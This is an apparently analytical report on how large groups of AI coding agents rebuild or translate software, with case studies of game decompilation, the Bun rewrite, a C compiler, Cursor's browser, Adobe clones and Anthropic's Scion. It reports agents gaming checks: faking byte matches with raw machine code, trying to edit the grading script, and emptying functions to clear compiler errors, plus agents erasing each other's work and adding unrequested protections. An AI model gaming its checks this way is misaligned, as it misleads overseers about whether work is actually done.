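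Larger teams also reached a given score sooner. On pandoc, the 128-agent team passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, the 32-agent team within an hour and the 8-agent team within an hour and a half. The single agent took somewhere between two and six hours. The researchers started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour, so only about 60 of the 128 were running at the half-hour mark, and they had worked about 15 agent-hours in total. The team was therefore at least 4 times as fast as one agent, and possibly 12 times, but used roughly 2.5 to 8 times as many agent-hours.

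By the same arithmetic, the 1,024 agents worked about seven times as many agent-hours as the 128 agents and gained 4 points. This apparently steep loss of efficiency probably overstates how quickly extra agents would stop helping on a platform. Pandoc has only about 104,000 lines of code, or about 100 for each of 1,024 agents. If 10,000 agents rebuilt a platform of 30 million lines, each would have 3,000 lines, about the same as in the 32-agent run on pandoc.

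Communication is more likely to limit such a project. Every worker in Agensh receives every other worker's notes, which is a milder form of Brooks's problem of pairwise communication. Zhan and colleagues limit most notes to 100 characters for this reason, but if each of 1,024 workers posted ten notes an hour, every worker would still receive about 10,000 an hour. With 10,000 workers on one platform, a shared board would have to be split by service, and agents would again miss what others were doing on other services.

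### What efficiency to expect

The efficiency *e* is a single agent's effort divided by the effort a team needs to produce a program about as good. The table measures effort by token cost, except for Agensh, where it uses agent-hours because the researchers reported no costs. Several teams also scored higher than the single agent, so these values somewhat understate their efficiency.

| Comparison | Effort, relative to one agent | Calendar time, relative to one agent | Implied efficiency |
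|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, random tasks | 2.6 to 3.8 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Lyu and colleagues, two-hour Opus 5.5 teams | about 0.9 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Samway and colleagues, all-Sol teams | 3 to 7 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| *When Parallelism Pays Off*, one agent per file | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Co-Coder | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc to 30% of tests | 2.5 to 8 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.4 |

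An efficiency above 1 is possible because a single agent has to carry one long conversation through the whole job. For planning, a range of about 0.13 to 1 seems reasonable. The low end fits agents that divide the work as they go and have to discover what to build, and the high end fits long jobs with a known structure and good tests.

In the earlier example, 10,000 agents at an efficiency of 0.5 needed 73 days for the parallel part of the work. At 0.13 they would need 281 days, and at 1 they would need 37. For a copy that needs 900 engineer-years, the parallel part would take 25 days at 0.13 and about 3 at 1. Whether a rebuild takes days can depend on efficiency alone, even before counting any serial work.

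These figures assume that efficiency at 10,000 agents matches what researchers measured with fewer than 130. The pandoc runs are the only evidence on this, and they leave out most of what a company would need to know. They stopped far short of a finished program, and the last tests to pass may be the hardest to divide among agents. Zhan and colleagues ran 1,024 agents on only one program, with a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A better test would have several hundred agents build a system of a million lines or more, made up of interdependent services, and continue until it passed its tests. It would also record the cost and compare the result with that of a much smaller team with the same budget and more time.

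## Large systems that groups of agents have built

Benchmark runs last hours or days, and most use small or medium-sized programs. In 2026, several developers and companies gave groups of agents much bigger jobs, often of 100,000 lines or more, and let them work for days, weeks or months. Nobody repeated these projects under controlled conditions, and most accounts come from the people who ran them. The projects are still some of the best evidence on what happens when agents have to finish a large system.

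The projects differed widely in how agents could check their work. The strictest used a script to compare the new program with the original byte by byte, while agents in the loosest had only public specifications and the original program's on-screen behavior to guide them.

### Rebuilding a game byte for byte

Companies sell games as *machine code*, the instructions that a processor runs, and keep the source code private. *Decompilation* means writing new source code that does what the machine code does. The developer Maurice Heumann used Claude and Codex agents to decompile Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 shooter. The project took three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*.

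In the first month, Heumann ran three agents that wrote code and one that reviewed it. They produced about 80% of the game's functions, the separate blocks of code that make up a program. The game looked closer to finished than it was, because it started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, according to IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*, an article from a Chinese technology news site.

The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. Agents had misjudged the types of data that functions took and how the game arranged that data in memory. They had also invented some logic and left some out. One change made looking up a setting orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let this through because it had no objective standard and the other agents' comments defending their changes swayed it. Heumann's team eventually deleted every comment from the source. They also tried to repair the first month's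 code, which took longer than starting again would have.

The team then replaced the reviewer's opinion with an automatic check. They obtained the compiler that the game's makers had used, so that the right source code would produce the same machine code. A script compiles each rebuilt function and compares it with the original byte by byte. The addresses of other functions and data change with their position in the program, so the script checks only that they refer to the right ones. A function that passes does exactly what the original does, bugs included, and the project's automated build retests it after later changes.

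The agents soon found ways around the check. Some wrote machine instructions directly into the source code, which gives a perfect match without recovering any readable source. Others tried to edit the script so it would skip their function. Heumann banned the first trick and had the automated build verify that the script was unchanged.

With the check in place, cheaper models that had earlier produced extremely bad code became useful, so Heumann could run more agents, reaching 17 by the end of September. Most ran Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, according to IT之家. After almost two more months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. The others are hard to match, partly because of how the original build tools arranged the finished program. Heumann believes they behave correctly and says the game is fully playable. Measured by amount of code, the matching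 share is probably below 83%, since long functions have more places to differ.

A more recent project did better in far less time. Aditya Singh rebuilt a 2004 test version of Resident Evil 4 for the GameCube, and the result matches the original completely, including all 110 add-on modules. The rebuilt code has more than 523,000 lines of C and C++ and took under seven days, according to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*. Agents using Claude Fable 5.1 worked almost continuously and needed no step-by-step goals, though Singh occasionally had to restart the software they ran in. They used just under 20 billion tokens, less than a twenty-fifth of what the Call of Duty project used.

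Singh had the advantages of a newer model than most of those Heumann used and a file, included with the test version, that listed the functions' original names. To get an exact match, the agents also rebuilt a 1999 compiler and modified it to see how it assigned values to the processor's registers. Even so, their source code needed 782 special markers whose only purpose was to make the compiler produce the right bytes, so it is not quite what the original programmers wrote.

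The check suits agents because it splits one enormous job into thousands of small ones, each with a definite answer. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere*, which covers the dozens of console games that people have recently moved to PCs, explains that an agent that writes nonsense can keep trying until it gets a match.

This method requires the platform's machine code. Owners have it, but outsiders can get only the parts that a company gives to its customers, such as a phone app. Intezer, a security company, ran into this limit when its agents rebuilt Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack's desktop app is available to anyone, and the agents' version worked well enough for the researchers to add a feature to it. But Slack's server isn't available, so the agents wrote a substitute, inferring what it should do from Slack's documentation and the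 messages that the real app exchanges with the real server, according to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). A substitute that works with the app may have little in common with a server that handles millions of users.

Intezer's three rebuilds also varied in quality. The closest to its original was a small piece of malware of about 3,100 lines, which the agents compared with it function by function. It scored 92.8% on a tool that measures how similar two programs are. The rebuilt version of Finder, Apple's file manager, still had gaps in features that depend on other parts of the operating system.

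### Rewriting code that a company already owns

The Bun rewrite relied on tests rather than matching bytes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the size of the original as 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. They are a strong but incomplete check, with 60,624 tests making almost 1.4 million comparisons on one version of Linux.

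Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. Another group of agents worked out when each piece of data should be deleted from memory, which programmers must state in Rust but not in Zig. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

Within two minutes of the start of the full translation, some agents sharing one copy of the code had run commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so the writer's reasoning could not sway them as the comments had in the Call of Duty project.

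At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the 64 agents then worked through. Some agents cleared errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed this and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Once the code compiled, the agents turned to the failing tests. In two days of runs on Bun's automated test system, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on Windows last. The rewrite took 11 days, and Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

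Sumner believes that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Three engineer-years in 11 days is about 100 times one engineer's pace, but only 1.6 times for each of 64 agents. That 1.6 corresponds to *s* × *e* (speed times efficiency) in the formula for calendar time, where the worked example used 5. The true value is somewhat higher, because 64 was the peak number of agents and the machine often froze when too many of them used its disk. The agents also spent much of their effort checking each other. Thousands of agents working this way would still get a lot done, but less than a single agent's speed would suggest.

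The tests missed the 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. In one, a Zig command that checks an assumption became a similar Rust command that the compiler removes from the version users get. The original line also did some necessary work, which stopped happening for users while the developers' version still ran correctly. In another, an agent had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

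Making the new code reliable took longer than the 11 days. After merging it, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and fed billions of random inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. Claude Code started using the Rust version in mid-June. When Sumner published this account in July, eight weeks after the merge, Bun had still released the Rust version only as a preview. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the project's success. But Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust files, including Bun's, in an installed copy of Claude Code.

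The rewrite also depended heavily on Sumner. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely's conditions for repeating it include a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output for patterns of mistakes. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of fixing it by hand.

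Other rewrites have been smaller or slower. Krieger's port of an internal tool at Anthropic produced 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. According to Anthropic, hundreds of agents took part, and Krieger ran the whole port three times, throwing away the first two results. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and spent about three weeks of working time on it. The team replaced one component at a time and made 135 releases. Some of the extra calendar time was probably needed to keep the product running while changing it.

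Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents switch its own code from one toolkit for building interfaces to another. The agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000 in just over three weeks. When the company reported the work, the new code had passed its automated tests but still needed careful review.

The largest codebase in these accounts is Stripe's. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had carried out a migration across 50 million lines of Stripe's Ruby code in a day, and that the work would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. A migration is a change made throughout the code, such as replacing an old way of doing a task with a new one. Anthropic was advertising a new product, and it does not give the number of lines changed, the kind of change or the number of agents.

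Even by Anthropic's account, the migration took much less work than a rebuild would. If the team had ten people, two months of their work would be under two engineer-years, while writing 50 million lines would take thousands. The result suggests that a large codebase is not a barrier when a change consists of many similar, separate edits. The agents also had a strong check on their work, since Stripe has about 100,000 files of Ruby tests.

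### A C compiler, with GCC as the reference

The Call of Duty and Bun agents had little to design, because the original program already determined how the parts fitted together. Agents writing a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, have more freedom because they can organise it however they like as long as the translated programs work.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. The job took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost almost $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, along with large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

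No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same job, the version-control system forced the second one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the common version, and a new agent with no conversation history took its place. Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicated code or criticising the design.

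Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests. The agents worked to pass whatever tests they were given, so a flawed test would lead them to solve the wrong problem. Carlini also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. The test program printed only a few lines, to keep each agent's conversation short. Because agents would spend hours running tests, it offered a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got its own fixed sample, so it could tell whether a change had broken something, and together the agents covered all the tests.

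While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent picked a small open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The agents could no longer divide the work when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single pass-or-fail task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes, so they did no better than one agent at that stage.

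Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used C compiler that could already build the kernel correctly. The kernel consists of thousands of source files. A compiler turns each one into its own piece of machine code, and another program joins the pieces. Pieces from two different compilers can therefore go into the same kernel. The method worked as follows:

1. The test program chose a random set of files for Claude's compiler and had GCC compile all the others, which were the large majority.
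2. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly, and the agent could try a different set.
3. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve Claude's files. The test program then gave some of them back to GCC and built the kernel again.
4. The agent repeated this until it had narrowed the fault down to a few files, and then fixed the bug in Claude's compiler that had caused it.

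Each agent drew a different random set of files, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. If one file out of 1,000 is at fault and each build rules out half of those left, ten builds are enough to find it. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

Debugging a complete system is normally hard to divide among agents, but GCC made it easier by supplying a correct version of every part except the ones under test. This moves work from *S*, the serial part of the formula for calendar time, to the part that extra agents can shorten. An owner rebuilding a platform could do something similar by running one new service among the old ones and seeing what breaks. An outsider can't do this with a competitor's platform, because they can't run the competitor's services alongside their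 own.

The compiler still relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because that code has to fit into 32 kilobytes and the agents' version took more than 60. The agents had begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these still had bugs, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. The compiler fails on some projects, and Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Carlini considers the Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's. Attempts to fix several of these problems failed, and by the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

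Some of these weaknesses are in areas that the tests covered poorly. A test that only compares a program's output with the correct output passes however slow the program is. Carlini made one agent responsible for producing efficient code, but that was evidently not enough.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects several other criticisms. One was that a person had to keep redesigning the tests and get the agents moving again when they all got stuck. This is fair, and Carlini's own account is mostly about that work. Another was that the models had trained on the code of existing compilers, so the agents were reproducing something familiar. That must have helped, but earlier versions of Claude had presumably seen much the same open-source code, and the compiler Opus 4.5 built could not compile any large real project. Steve Sinofsky objected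 to comparisons with GCC's 37-year history because GCC fully supported the C of its day in 1987 and spent the following decades keeping up with new languages, processors and tools. The agents did not repeat those 37 years of work, though they did produce a compiler that could build a modern kernel in two weeks.

### A browser built by up to 2,000 agents

Cursor's browser, FastRender, was built by more than a hundred times as many agents as the compiler, with a weaker check on the result. The company wanted to learn how to coordinate large groups of agents, and chose a browser as the test because it is a very large program with detailed public specifications.

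Cursor's first designs for coordinating agents failed. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a single shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Agents held the file too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them did about as much as two or three. That is an efficiency of 0.10 to 0.15, around the bottom of the range in the controlled tests. Carlini's agents claimed jobs without this trouble, perhaps because each job had its own small file and no agent had to wait for a turn. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

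The design that worked gave agents different roles. *Planners* studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. *Workers* each took a task and finished it without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a *judge* decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started with fresh agents. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and settle conflicts, but it slowed the others down, and workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

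The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, told Willison in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with around 300 on each machine, and together made thousands of changes an hour. Most changes did not conflict, because the planners had divided the work well. Nobody could steer the agents once they had started. They could read the web's official specifications, see the compiler's error messages, and compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

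The browser could load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the agents had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it. Willison had not expected an AI-built browser before 2029. He tried this one for an earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), and was very impressed. Google's home page looked mostly right apart from some badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign.

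Other programmers were more critical. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, accused the company of overstating its result. The critic, posting in a forum as embedding-shape, tried to compile each of the last 100 versions of the code, and every one failed. A later version compiled. The published code also came without build instructions, which Cursor added after the criticism.

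Lin said that the build errors had been fixed, and told Willison that the agents were allowed to introduce small errors. Requiring them to prove that every change compiled would have left thousands of agents waiting for one another. Lin said the errors stayed at a steady rate rather than accumulating. That is plausible, since at thousands of changes an hour, 100 versions might cover only a few minutes. Lin's account does not explain why Cursor published the code before producing a version that outsiders could build.

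The second criticism was that the agents had used existing libraries, although Cursor had said that they built the browser from scratch. Several parts relied on outside code, including Taffy, which works out where things go on a page. One agent had added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because the browser's own engine wasn't ready. Lin admitted to Willison that the instructions had never limited outside code. Posting as wilsonzlin, Lin proposed that a browser could reasonably use any library that other major browsers use, and said that the agents were replacing some of the rest. Lin rejected the charge that the agents had only connected existing parts, and listed several systems that they were building themselves. One of these, the JavaScript engine, had started as a copy of one of Lin's personal projects.

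The most serious objection came from a browser engineer who replied to wilsonzlin in the same discussion. The engineer accepted that the agents had written much of the code themselves, and thought that this was the problem. The engineer said that the part that decides when to redraw a page did not follow the web's specifications, and that the code was too tangled for an expert to understand. The engineer thought the design could never support a real browser, and that agents should only fill in features within a structure that human experts have set up. If the engineer is right, more weeks of the same process would have added code without bringing a complete browser much closer. Lin told Willison that Cursor had never meant the browser for real use.

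A rival project suggests that much of Cursor's code was unnecessary for simply showing a page. The critic embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which wrote a browser that displays ordinary pages. It has 20,000 lines of code, about an eightieth as many as Cursor's. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it uses no Rust libraries but relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Nobody has compared the two browsers on the same set of pages, and Cursor's agents tried to cover many more of the web's features.

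### Copies of Adobe's programs

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a software engineer with 15 years of experience, released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, the video editor Premiere and the photo organiser Lightroom. He wrote them in Rust with Claude Opus 5.5. *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* (Leong, 2026) reports that Thomas promised to match all of Adobe's core features within a month. Mint's *What is ArtCraft?* reports that the project, ArtCraft, soon had 13 programs, among them a word processor, a spreadsheet and a design tool for engineers.

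Thomas says the programs come from public specifications and from watching how the originals behave, not from Adobe's code. These are weak guides for agents. A specification can fully describe a file format, but no public document describes exactly how moving a Photoshop slider changes a picture. An agent can watch the original, but it needs a way to know which of the thousands of controls it has not tried.

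The results look much more complete than they are. PhotoCraft, the imitation of Photoshop, closely resembles the original in its layout and shortcuts. But it meets only about 25% to 35% of a professional's daily needs, according to information from the project reported in *Lập trình viên dùng AI tạo 7 ứng dụng miễn phí*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. Content-Aware Fill, which removes an object and invents a background to replace it, is incomplete, and PhotoCraft cannot run the plug-ins that many professionals use.

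*I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* (Creative Bloq, 2026) describes testing the Lightroom clone on photographs of a cat. Most of the main controls were in roughly the right places, and those for light and colour worked as expected. Sharpening left fuzzy marks even at an ordinary setting. When asked to select the cat, the clone seemed to select a round area instead, while Lightroom found the cat at once.

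An automatic comparison might have caught the sharpening fault. Someone with a copy of Lightroom could apply the same setting to the same photograph in both programs and measure how far the results differ. Agents could then work to make the difference small. Doing this for every control in 13 programs would be a large project. It might also raise legal problems, because critics already dispute Thomas's statement that nothing in the programs derives from Adobe's work.

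Thomas described the programs as very early versions, and they have probably improved since. One engineer used agents to build seven usable but unfinished programs, which no single person could have done a few years ago. Still, a program that imitates a third of what professionals need is much further from being a replacement than it looks in the screenshots.

### Why some results were more complete

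The table sets the projects side by side.

| Project | Main check | Agents at once | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident Evil 4 | Whole program, byte for byte | Not reported | Under 7 days | Complete match |
| Call of Duty | Each function, byte for byte | 4, later 17 | 3 months | 99% of functions present, 83% matching |
| Bun in Rust | Over a million comparisons in existing tests | Up to 64 | 11 days | All tests passed, 19 regressions found later |
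| C compiler | Public test suites, then GCC | 16 | 2 weeks | 99% on most suites, slow output, not a replacement for GCC |
| FastRender | Specifications, screenshots and the Rust compiler | Up to about 2,000 | About a week | Displays many pages, no JavaScript |
| PhotoCraft | Specifications and the original's visible behaviour | Not reported | Not reported | 25% to 35% of a professional's daily needs |

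The projects with the best checks came closest to finishing, and the one with the most agents was among the furthest from it. This alone is weak evidence that checks matter more than the number of agents. The agents with the best checks also had the most information about what to build, because the game's machine code and Bun's source code specified everything the new program had to do. The jobs also differed in size, and Cursor was studying coordination instead of trying to ship a browser.

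Thomas used Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the Opus 4.6 that built the compiler, but got a less complete result, so model quality does not explain the pattern.

Changes within a single project are better evidence, because most other things stayed the same. In two projects, a better check did what more agents could not have done. The Call of Duty agents worked from the same machine code throughout. They wrote faulty code for a month without the byte check, but even cheaper models did useful work with it. Carlini's 16 agents made no headway on the Linux kernel until GCC let each of them test a different set of files, and then they finished it.

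A useful check must be strict and must also let agents divide the work. The byte check tests each function on its own, and Bun's tests and compiler errors gave the agents thousands of separate jobs. If a check gives only one result for the whole system, such as whether Linux starts, every agent gets stuck on the same fault. Adding agents therefore sped up some projects but would not have helped others.

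The check also has to be hard to cheat. Agents on the Call of Duty project tried to change the script that graded them, and the Bun agents emptied functions to get rid of compiler errors. Neither case required malice, because the agents had been told to make the errors go away. Anthropic recommends testing the check before a migration by running it on the original program, which should pass, and on a deliberately broken version, which should fail. With thousands of agents working, a loophole that one of them finds could spread through much of the code before anyone notices.

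These projects make fast translation look feasible at a larger scale than anyone has tried, provided the owner has good tests. A platform of 30 million lines is about 56 times the size of Bun's original code. If it divided into 56 parts as well tested as Bun, each led by an engineer like Sumner, about 3,600 agents might translate all of them in the same 11 days. Joining the parts would take additional time, and few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's for every part of their code. Finding 56 engineers who know their parts that well might be harder than finding the computing capacity.

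An outsider is in a much weaker position because it has no machine code for the servers, no tests, and no working services to compare with its own. It could record the platform's responses to many requests and check its copy against them, much as Epoch AI's visible tests do for smaller programs. But a live platform's responses change from day to day, so a mismatch would not always mean a fault in the copy. Until someone finds a way around this, agents copying a rival's platform would probably produce something like PhotoCraft, which looks right well before it works.

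## What a working platform needs besides its code

A company trying to run a rival service would have a lot left to do even if its agents wrote perfect code. More agents would speed up some of this work, but much of it depends on other people's decisions or simply takes time.

| Task | What more agents could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users need | Building prototypes, summarising feedback | People trying the prototypes and deciding what they want |
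| Testing under real load | Building simulators, trying random inputs, fixing faults | Faults that appear only with real users or after weeks of running |
| Security review | Searching the code for holes | Experts deciding which risks to accept |
| Moving data without interrupting service | Writing the conversion software, comparing old and new records | Copying the data and switching users over in stages |
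| Running the system | Watching for faults and repairing many of them | Hard decisions, for as long as the service exists |
| Licences | Drafting applications and contracts | Negotiation and approval by other organisations |
| Users and their data | Very little | Persuading people to join, then waiting for them to use the service |

### Where Scion's five months went

Scion, Anthropic's system for storing its code, is a good test of these judgements because a whole company depends on it. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Git, the standard tool, no longer suited the company. Git gives every user a complete copy of the code and its history so people can work offline. At Anthropic, the history of the main version takes up almost 100 gigabytes, and automated tests fetch the code about 25 million times a day, according to @IT. Sending everything each time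 would mean moving over 600 petabytes a day. Scion sends each job only the files it reads, and its servers do the merging.

Newman writes in Second Thoughts that each phase of such a project, starting with finding out what people need, would traditionally take many months at best. Scion's engineers had an easier start than most because their users were their own colleagues and, above all, Claude. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a short comment on the company's post, quotes a Scion engineer who was asked about the lack of offline support. The engineer said it wasn't important because Claude was by far the heaviest user and was always online.

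Another Anthropic team, which works on Claude Code, now finds out what users want by building prototypes, getting many colleagues to use them and acting on the feedback. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says the team had written a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. Agents build prototypes quickly, so a team can try more ideas, but it still has to wait for people to use each one. A company with outside customers would probably wait longer, since it can't ask them all to try a prototype the same day.

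Some of Scion's design came from older systems. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, writing as an engineer who works on source control at the data company Databricks, says that Anthropic copied one of the central ideas, storing each change as a list of the files it affects, from Mononoke, the open-source server behind Meta's source control. Anthropic updated its post two days after publication to say more about the projects that had pioneered its techniques. Meta's *Sapling* (2022) announced the release of the part of Meta's system that engineers use directly, after ten years of development according to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Sapling* (2024). Comparing Anthropic's five months with Google's more than four years therefore credits agents with some savings that came from other people's earlier work.

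@IT reports that every engineer on the project rated Claude as better than themselves at writing code. The engineers still decided how the systems should fit together and which trade-offs to make. They often had to stop Claude from breaking a basic rule of the design or adding protection against unlikely problems. Some of this protection came from having agents look for flaws in the code, a method Anthropic found very effective but sometimes short-sighted. The engineers still review every change, but they now check what it is meant to do instead of reading each line.

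Willison describes a chart in Anthropic's post that gives the best clue to how the five months were divided. The chart shows how many changes went through Git's usual review process and how many went through Antique, the review tool that the same seven people built. Antique first appears in late May, overtakes the old process in mid-June and has almost replaced it by mid-July, so the switch took about seven weeks, a third of the five months. Scion itself may have followed a different schedule. The team started around the time Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released in April, so it probably had a first version of Antique within two or three months.

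More agents would probably not have made the project much faster. According to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026), Anthropic has said that it uses far more tokens on its own development than other companies could realistically pay for. If agents had been the limit, Anthropic could have added more. The limit was more likely the attention of seven engineers and the care needed to move a working company onto a new system. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) discusses a paper on employment at Anthropic, which found that agents there spend more time waiting for human input than working. Hochstein notes that the paper doesn't establish whether idle agents matter to the business, but they would matter a great deal to a company trying to finish a platform in three days.

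### Renting what agents need not build

Scion's builders also relied on existing services for some of the hardest parts. Scion keeps its data in Spanner, Google's database service, and in a commercial file storage service. Newman expects most custom systems to work this way for some time, with agents writing the company-specific parts and established services handling storage, logins and similar basics.

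The main reason to build on an existing storage service is that losing data is much worse than most other failures. If agents write a faulty button, someone can fix it the next day, but a fault that scrambles stored records may destroy the only copy. Spanner has run for years under heavy use, and Newman thinks building on such a service makes it much easier to design a system that can recover from its own bugs. Large storage services are also cheaper to run per unit of data.

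Using commercial services reduces both the code a company's agents must write to rebuild a platform and the testing that code needs. A team that had to write its own version of Spanner would face a much longer project than Scion. A platform that has outgrown commercial services, or that cannot legally keep its data with another company, would not have this advantage.

### Testing, security and daily running

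Agents helped Scion most clearly in testing. They simulated how Scion would work with other source control systems, tested it with random inputs and limited how many requests it would accept. Scion became one of the most thoroughly tested systems its engineers had worked on, in the time a human team might have needed for basic tests alone.

But a simulation contains only the situations its makers thought of, and some faults show up only after long use. If a new system has a serious fault once a month on average, it has about a 5% chance of running for three months without one. A company would therefore need to see three trouble-free months to be 95% sure that serious faults were rarer than once a month. A hundred copies running simulated traffic could collect three months of running time in a day, but they would miss any fault caused by something the simulation left out. In *Scaling Mercurial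 at Facebook*, Facebook (2014) describes watching one change to its source control in real use for a couple of months before making it the default.

Companies can take more risk when they can undo mistakes quickly. With thousands of changes arriving at the same time, Anthropic could no longer check them one at a time before merging. It now runs more of its automated tests after merging a change but before releasing it to users, and Claude quickly repairs the resulting conflicts. This suits an internal tool, whose users can report problems to the people who built it. A payments company would probably want more checks before a fault could affect anyone's account.

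In security, too, agents do much of the searching and people keep some of the decisions. Fung says verification, code review and security became the main constraints on the Claude Code team once writing code stopped slowing it down. Claude checks style, finds bugs and writes tests. Lawyers still judge legal risk, and specialists review security-sensitive code, including the points where a system decides whom to trust. Anthropic also writes its security rules into its agents' instructions, which prevents some mistakes before any review. Its security agents can read past reviews and staff discussions, because the code alone doesn't show why a risk was acceptable.

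More agents could therefore find holes much faster, since they can examine different parts of the code at once, but they would not shorten the wait for a specialist. If 1,000 agents each sent one sensitive change a day to ten specialists, and each review took 15 minutes, every specialist would have 25 hours of reviews a day. The company would have to hire more specialists, let agents make more of the decisions, or slow down. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents write changes in seconds that then wait hours for validation, security review or release. GitLab sells tools for those stages, so it has a reason to emphasise the delays, but Fung describes the same problem inside Anthropic.

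Agents can help look after a system once it is running. Anthropic's engineers assign copies of Claude, which they call "superfans", to watch individual parts of Scion and report in the company's chat channels. The engineers say the superfans notice subtle problems that people used to miss. Good design helps too. Scion needs about a two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the several hundred Git servers it replaced, so there are fewer machines to look after. But this work never finishes, and a platform built in three days would need people responsible for it for as long as it runs.

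### Moving without stopping

Moving data and users to the new system can be the slowest part of replacing a working one. The company has to copy the old records, keep both copies in sync while people continue working, check that they agree, and switch users over in small groups to limit the damage from a fault.

Agents can speed up the preparation. Scion's engineers wrote by hand most of the software that converts Git's history. They then had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview rewrite it, and the result ran four times as fast and used a twentieth of the memory. This shortens the conversion, but the company still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to switch.

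A platform with far more data would also be physically limited by how fast it could copy that data to new machines. Copying 100 petabytes over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second would take 93 days. Ten such connections would cut this to about nine days, and a platform that could leave its data where it is would avoid most of the wait. Agents could reduce the amount to copy by finding duplicates, but adding more agents would not make the connection faster.

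Other organisations would have to move even more than Anthropic did. Scion depends on Anthropic's own tools for code review, search and testing, so a company that adopted it would have to replace those as well. GitLab says that most large companies can't move their source control to new infrastructure just to handle more work. The same code would be worth less to them than to Anthropic, because the cost of moving could exceed the benefit.

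### Element Logic's four days

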